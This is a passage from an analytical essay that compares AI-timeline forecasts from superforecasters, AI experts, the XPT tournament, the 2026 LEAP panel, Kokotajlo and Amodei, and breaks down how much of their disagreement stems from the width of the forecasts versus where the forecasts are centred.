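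Ratios show clearly what share of the gap is due to spread, but not how many years. If the generalist's figures are four and sixteen years, the share is 40%. Giving the insider the generalist's proportional spread moves his median from five years to eight, a change of three years. Giving the generalist the insider's proportional spread moves her median from sixteen years to ten, a change of six. Both results are correct, and they differ because the same ratio changes a long wait by more years than a short one.

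### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters first forecast AI timelines with rewards for accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar describes the design in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general. They worked through four stages, refined their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for well-argued reasons. On long-run questions the institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, because it could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners.

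One question was when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Hadshar calls this "advanced AI". This is a lower bar than what most people now mean by AGI.

| Group | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
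| Superforecasters (32–34 people) | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| AI experts (9 people) | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

Each date is the median of the members' answers at that percentile. The intervals therefore reflect how uncertain a typical member is, without the disagreement between members that averaging their probabilities would add.

Measured in years, the 14-year gap between the medians looks mostly like spread. Six years come from the superforecasters' later 5th percentile, which is 2035 instead of the experts' 2029. The other eight come from the distance between the 5th percentile and the median, which is 25 years for the superforecasters and 17 for the experts.

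The result reverses when spread is measured in ratios. Counted from 2022, the superforecasters' median wait is 2.9 times their wait until the 5th percentile, and the experts' is 3.4 times theirs. The superforecasters' 95th percentile is 7.5 times as far away as their 5th, and the experts' is 11 times as far away. By both measures, the superforecasters were proportionally more certain. If all the experts' waits were lengthened by the same proportion until their 5th percentile reached 2035, their median would be 2067, seven years later than the superforecasters' actual median. The superforecasters' later 5th percentile therefore explains about 135% of the proportional gap between the medians, and their narrower spread offsets the extra 35%.

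I would not put much weight on the generalists' narrower spread, because the expert group had only nine people. If the experts' 5th percentile had been 2030 instead of 2029, the two groups' proportional spreads on the early side would have been almost the same. The larger group of 23 or 24 experts, which includes specialists in other risks, had the same 5th percentile and median, so the pattern does not depend on one or two AI specialists. Even if the spreads were equal, the generalists' later start would explain the whole gap.

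Spread would explain the gap only if the superforecasters agreed with the experts about the early years. Their 5th percentile would then be 2029, the same as the experts', and keeping their median at 2060 would require a σ of about 1.03. A lognormal through their actual 5th percentile and median has a σ of 0.65 and gives advanced AI about a 0.5% chance by 2029, compared with the experts' 5%.

In a separate question, the two groups estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Their answers confirm that they disagreed about the near term.

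| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The experts thought AGI was nine times as likely to arrive by 2030 as the superforecasters did. A lognormal fitted through each group's first and last figures has a σ of 0.76 for the superforecasters and 0.92 for the experts, so the superforecasters again had the narrower distribution. Interpolating between the later dates gives a median of roughly 2071 for the superforecasters and 2052 for the experts.

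With only five AI experts, the 9% could easily have been 5% or 15%. The experts' estimates also spread out during the tournament. On the Bostrom question, their standard deviation roughly tripled, while the superforecasters' fell by 42%. The superforecasters may have ended up close to one another because of good arguments in their teams, or just because people with similar habits of mind had talked for four months.

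Not all generalists agreed with them. In a January 2023 forecast that Hadshar lists, Samotsvety, a group of competition forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. A lognormal through the first two figures has a σ of about 1.6 and a median of 2039. In proportional terms, this distribution is about twice as wide as the tournament superforecasters' on the Bostrom question, but its median is about 30 years earlier. The comparison is imperfect because Samotsvety defined AGI by a demanding Turing test and answered after the launch of ChatGPT, whereas the tournament closed a month before it. Still, these cases give little support to the idea that generalists have late medians because they are so uncertain.

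### How much the wording moved the same people

The institute also surveyed participants after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023. This time it defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median probability of this by 2070 was 13% among the 78 superforecasters who answered and 20% among the 23 AI experts.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The superforecasters who answered both questions had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, but they gave only a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. Perhaps they thought Bostrom would call something AGI well before it could replace all human labour. That would not explain other inconsistencies. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a chance of 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise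 within 50 years, or by 2072. They also gave a 3.75% chance of a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070 when the survey called it "transformative AI", but a 3% chance of the same growth by 2100 when it did not.

Changing the milestone from "advanced AI" to AI that replaces human labour moved the superforecasters' median from 2060 to well beyond 2070. That shift is at least about as large as the gap between superforecasters and experts. The gap between medians from different questions can't be split into location and spread, because the difference between the milestones would be counted as one or the other, and no one could tell which.

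### The tournament's forecasts in Cotra's model

Another way to look for the source of the disagreement is to put the superforecasters' answers into Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors model. The tournament asked about hardware prices, spending on training and the efficiency of algorithms, which are all inputs to the model. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, used the superforecasters' median answers and left Cotra's distribution over computing requirements unchanged.

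| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, 2025 or 2024 (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run, 2025 or 2024 | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

With Cotra's inputs, the chance that the necessary compute is available is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. With the superforecasters' inputs, it is about 3%, 20% and 60%. Hadshar puts the corresponding median at about 2090, compared with Cotra's 2050. (Her companion article gives about 2080.)

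The growth of spending made the most difference, followed by the speed at which computation gets cheaper. At a doubling time of 8.4 years, the largest training run would cost about $300 million in 2050, less than a third of what Cotra expected in 2025. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but not by enough to make up for this. (The question about algorithms covered only image recognition and ran only to 2030, so it is a poor match for her input.)

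In this exercise, the superforecasters' inputs leave uncertainty about the requirement unchanged and only slow the growth of available compute. That delays the median by decades but hardly changes the proportional spread. If waits are counted from 2020, the year of Cotra's requirement estimates, a lognormal through the 2030 and 2100 figures has a σ of 0.96 with her inputs and 0.97 with the superforecasters'. Slower growth lengthens short and long waits by about the same factor, as tripling every wait would.

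According to Hadshar, many forecasters expected so little growth because they took the current cost of training and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra worked backwards from what companies or governments might be willing to pay. Some used outdated hardware prices and so predicted future prices higher than those already on offer. One team suggested that "maybe the recent spending spree was just researchers showing off". Others pointed out that good training text was running short, or that budgets could keep growing for only a few more years. None of these is an appeal to general uncertainty, and all except the outdated prices are reasons to expect slow progress.

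Several of the forecasts soon proved too low. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, already more than the superforecasters' median for 2024. In a discussion of Hadshar's own assessment, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Daniel Kokotajlo was baffled by how low the forecasts were. He cited a median of about $100 million for the largest run in 2030, with $250 million at the aggressive end. Another commenter pointed out that the forecasters answered before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI and before anyone outside knew much about GPT-4. That is a fair excuse for the low median but a weaker one for the low upper limit, since wide uncertainty should have left room for a billion-dollar run by 2030. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* later found Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices fairly accurate.

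Kokotajlo also thought the exercise missed the main point because the tournament didn't ask about the requirement distribution, which matters most in Cotra's model. With the requirements he considered reasonable and all Cotra's other inputs, he got a median of about 2030. The same model therefore gives a median of about 2030, 2050 or 2090, depending on how much compute AGI needs and how fast compute grows. Hadshar replied that the growth inputs matter a lot with Cotra's requirements but hardly at all with Kokotajlo's low ones. Another commenter thought even Kokotajlo's dates would be noticeably later if spending barely grew, though forecasters who shared his view of the requirements would probably expect more spending too.

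We don't know what requirement distribution the superforecasters would have chosen, or how wide it would have been. They would probably have rejected the model. With their inputs, it gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while they gave 3.75%, using the definition based on economic growth. Slow growth in compute explains only part of their scepticism.

### The same exercise with Epoch's model

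*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeated the test with Epoch AI's model. Epoch's inputs, which extrapolate from past trends, gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI. The superforecasters' inputs gave 2065, and the tournament experts' inputs gave 2052.

The two most important inputs were again growth rates. Epoch's 80% interval for the yearly growth of spending was 34% to 91%. The superforecasters' 90% interval was 6.4% to 11%. For algorithms, Epoch had 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and the superforecasters 0.09 to 0.2. As *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* points out, the intervals do not overlap on either input. The superforecasters' intervals are also proportionally narrower than Epoch's, even though a 90% interval should be wider than an 80% one. (Hadshar derived them from forecasts for particular years, so the widths are only approximate.)

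The model gave transformative AI a 70% chance by 2050 with Epoch's inputs and 38% with the superforecasters'. The median wait, counting from 2023, is 13 years with Epoch's inputs and 42 with the superforecasters'. These figures imply a σ of about 1.4 in both cases. So in this model too, the superforecasters' inputs make every wait about three times as long but barely change the proportional spread.

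The experts' range for spending growth, 5.7% to 19.5%, was wider than the superforecasters', but their inputs gave a median 13 years earlier. Most of that difference comes from the higher growth rates at the top of the experts' range, and a little comes from their higher estimate of current spending.

### The expert panel in 2026

The tournament's forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because both groups have since seen four years of rapid progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has newer figures. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90%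 of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Conditional on that, the experts' 25th percentile was 2039, their median 2050 and their 75th percentile 2065. The superforecasters, who are the generalists on this panel, also gave 80%, but they expected AGI slightly earlier, with a conditional median of 2047.

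The institute's summary gives quartiles for the experts but not for the superforecasters, so those figures can't show how much of the three-year gap between the two groups comes from spread. Answers to another question in the same survey suggest that their distributions are similar. Panelists divided their probability among levels of impact that AI might have by 2040. Experts gave an average of 35% to "technology of the century", 24% to "technology of the millennium" and 11% to a change comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. These averages combine each panelist's uncertainty with disagreement among panelists, but two groups with very different attitudes to uncertainty would be unlikely to match so closely.

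The large gap is between the whole panel and the insiders. Murphy and colleagues noted in 2025 that the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were claiming. Kokotajlo's distribution from March 2026 can be compared with the panel's because the two date from about the same time. He gave a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029, which puts his 25th percentile about two and a half years away. His median was four years away. For the panel's experts, the 25th percentile is 13 years away and the median is 24.

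| | Insider (Kokotajlo) | Panel's experts | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until 25th percentile | 2.5 | 13 | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| From 25th percentile to median | 1.5 | 11 | 9.5 | – |
| Median wait | 4 | 24 | 20 | 6 |

Spread accounts for almost half of the gap measured in years, but about 8% of the gap measured in ratios. If Kokotajlo kept his 25th percentile and adopted the experts' proportional spread, his median would be about seven months later, and the other 19 years of the gap would remain.

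The 8% is sensitive to his 25th percentile, which is a rough reading. If the true wait is two years, spread's share is slightly negative, and if it is three, 18%. The condition that AGI arrives before 2100 has little effect. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the experts' median to about 2057 and raises the share to about 11%.

If the experts agreed with Kokotajlo about the early years and differed only in spread, their 25th percentile would be two and a half years away. With their median of 24 years, that would require a σ of about 3.4, which would put their 90th percentile almost 1,800 years away. Their actual quartiles imply a σ between 0.7 and 0.9. On the early side of that distribution, and after allowing for the 20%, a typical expert gives AGI roughly a 3% chance within five years, whereas Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

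Differences between the definitions could make the dates earlier or later. Kokotajlo's milestone requires AI to match top human experts, a higher bar than the panel's 90th-percentile professional. But the panel's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and widely acknowledged. Panelists also have to predict what panelists will say, a problem that titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raised about an earlier question. This wording probably makes the dates later, since it may take a while for more than half of several hundred people to agree that AGI exists. If the panelists allowed five years for that, removing the lag would shrink the gap to 15 years and raise spread's share to about a quarter. Five years seems long to me, but even then location would still account for most of the gap.

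### Agreement about tasks, disagreement about AGI

The panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were close, at 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That passed the public's forecast and almost reached the other two with more than seven months of 2026 left.

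The groups' forecasts diverge over the next doubling or so. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, which would bring AI to eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts must therefore have expected progress to slow, or have allowed for a good chance that it would. The public's forecast looks more like a pure effect of spread, because its near-term expectation is almost the same as the experts' but its median is seven years later. But a forecaster who confidently expects progress to stall in 2027 would give the same two numbers, so they don't show whether the public was more uncertain or expected a stall.

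The superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks in 2028 and AGI to arrive nineteen years later, in 2047. A forecaster can accept fast progress on tests and still have a late median if she thinks the tests measure only a small part of what AGI requires. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes this point about Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree about how much can be learned from benchmarks about progress towards human-level AI. In the forecasts that Epoch AI collected, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster improvement on benchmarks. Forecasters therefore disagree about both the speed of benchmark progress and its relevance to AGI, and both disagreements are differences in the location of their forecasts rather than the spread.

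A small pilot survey suggests the same thing. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results. The two groups gave similar chances of much faster AI progress, 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Eighteen people are too few to establish much, but if the pattern holds, generalists and specialists would draw similar conclusions from the same evidence and disagree mainly about whether to expect that evidence soon.

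Generalists may also be slow to adjust their near-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier round of the panel, reports that benchmark results had already outpaced most forecasters' expectations.

### Dario Amodei's two forecasts

Kokotajlo's distribution is unusually wide for an insider. Dario Amodei's statements from early 2025 suggest a much narrower one, so a difference in spread is more likely to explain the gap between his forecast and the panel's. In January he said AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and in February he said a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

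If the two phrases describe the same milestone, they are enough to fit a lognormal. If the most likely date is the beginning of 2027, about two years after he wrote, and "almost certainly" means a 95% chance by the end of 2030, then σ is about 0.5 and the median falls in September 2027. Reading "almost certainly" as 90% gives a σ of 0.58, and reading it as 99% gives 0.40, but the median changes little, staying in the second half of 2027 or within weeks of it.

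Now keep his most likely date and widen the distribution. The panel's σ of 0.7 to 0.9 is the natural comparison.

| σ | Median | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Amodei's statements) | September 2027 | 95% |
| 0.7 | May 2028 | 80% |
| 0.9 | August 2029 | 62% |
| 1.5 | early 2044 | 22% |

If Amodei's forecast kept its most likely date but had the panel's spread, his median would be between eight months and two years later. Keeping his 10th percentile fixed instead gives nearly the same result. His median is about 20 years earlier than the superforecasters' and almost 23 years earlier than the experts'.

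Spread looks more important when the calculation starts from the panel's forecast. If the panel kept its 25th percentile of 2039 but adopted Amodei's σ, its median would move from 2050 to about 2044. When the gap is measured as a ratio, spread accounts for about 12% of it from either starting point.

A σ of 1.5 brings his median close to the panel's but contradicts what he said. It implies a 22% chance of arrival by the date he called almost certain, and only about 7% by the date he considered most likely. The panel's experts did not hold such a forecast either, since their quartiles imply a most likely date in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

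Amodei's newer statements leave more room for delay. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". In the same essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he wrote that if the exponential trend continues, AI "cannot possibly be more than a few years" from surpassing people at essentially everything. He conceded that the trend might not continue. His earlier forecast may have rested on the same condition without stating it. If so, his unconditional distribution was always wider than σ = 0.5, but its median would not have been much later. If we assume a 20% chance that the trend fails, and that powerful AI would then arrive only after 2030, the median would move from September 2027 to about February 2028.

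A month later, in an interview with Patel, he said the underlying exponential had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" at 50% within one to three years and 90% within ten, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei 访谈*, a Chinese summary of the interview (宝玉, 2026).

At the middle of that range, his median was two years away, in early 2028, and σ was about 1.26. (It would be 0.9 with a median of three years and 1.8 with a median of one.) His distribution had been narrower than the panel's and was now probably wider, about as wide as Kokotajlo's and Ord's, but his median had moved by only roughly five months. This is the closest thing in the public record to an experiment in which an insider adopts a generalist's spread, and the gap barely changed.

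Amodei's caution about spending fits the wider forecast better than the older one. Fortune (2026) reports that Patel asked him why Anthropic did not spend more on data centres if such powerful AI was near. Amodei answered that he was confident of reaching the technical milestone soon, but that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. This caution is partly about how soon revenue will follow the technology, so it doesn't show how uncertain he is about the technology itself.

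Amodei's milestone, a population of AI systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners, is also more demanding than the panel's, which is one affordable system that beats most professionals. He still gives his milestone a 90% chance within ten years, while the experts' quartiles, combined with their 20% chance of no AGI this century, imply about 13% for theirs. Using the same definition for both would probably widen the disagreement.
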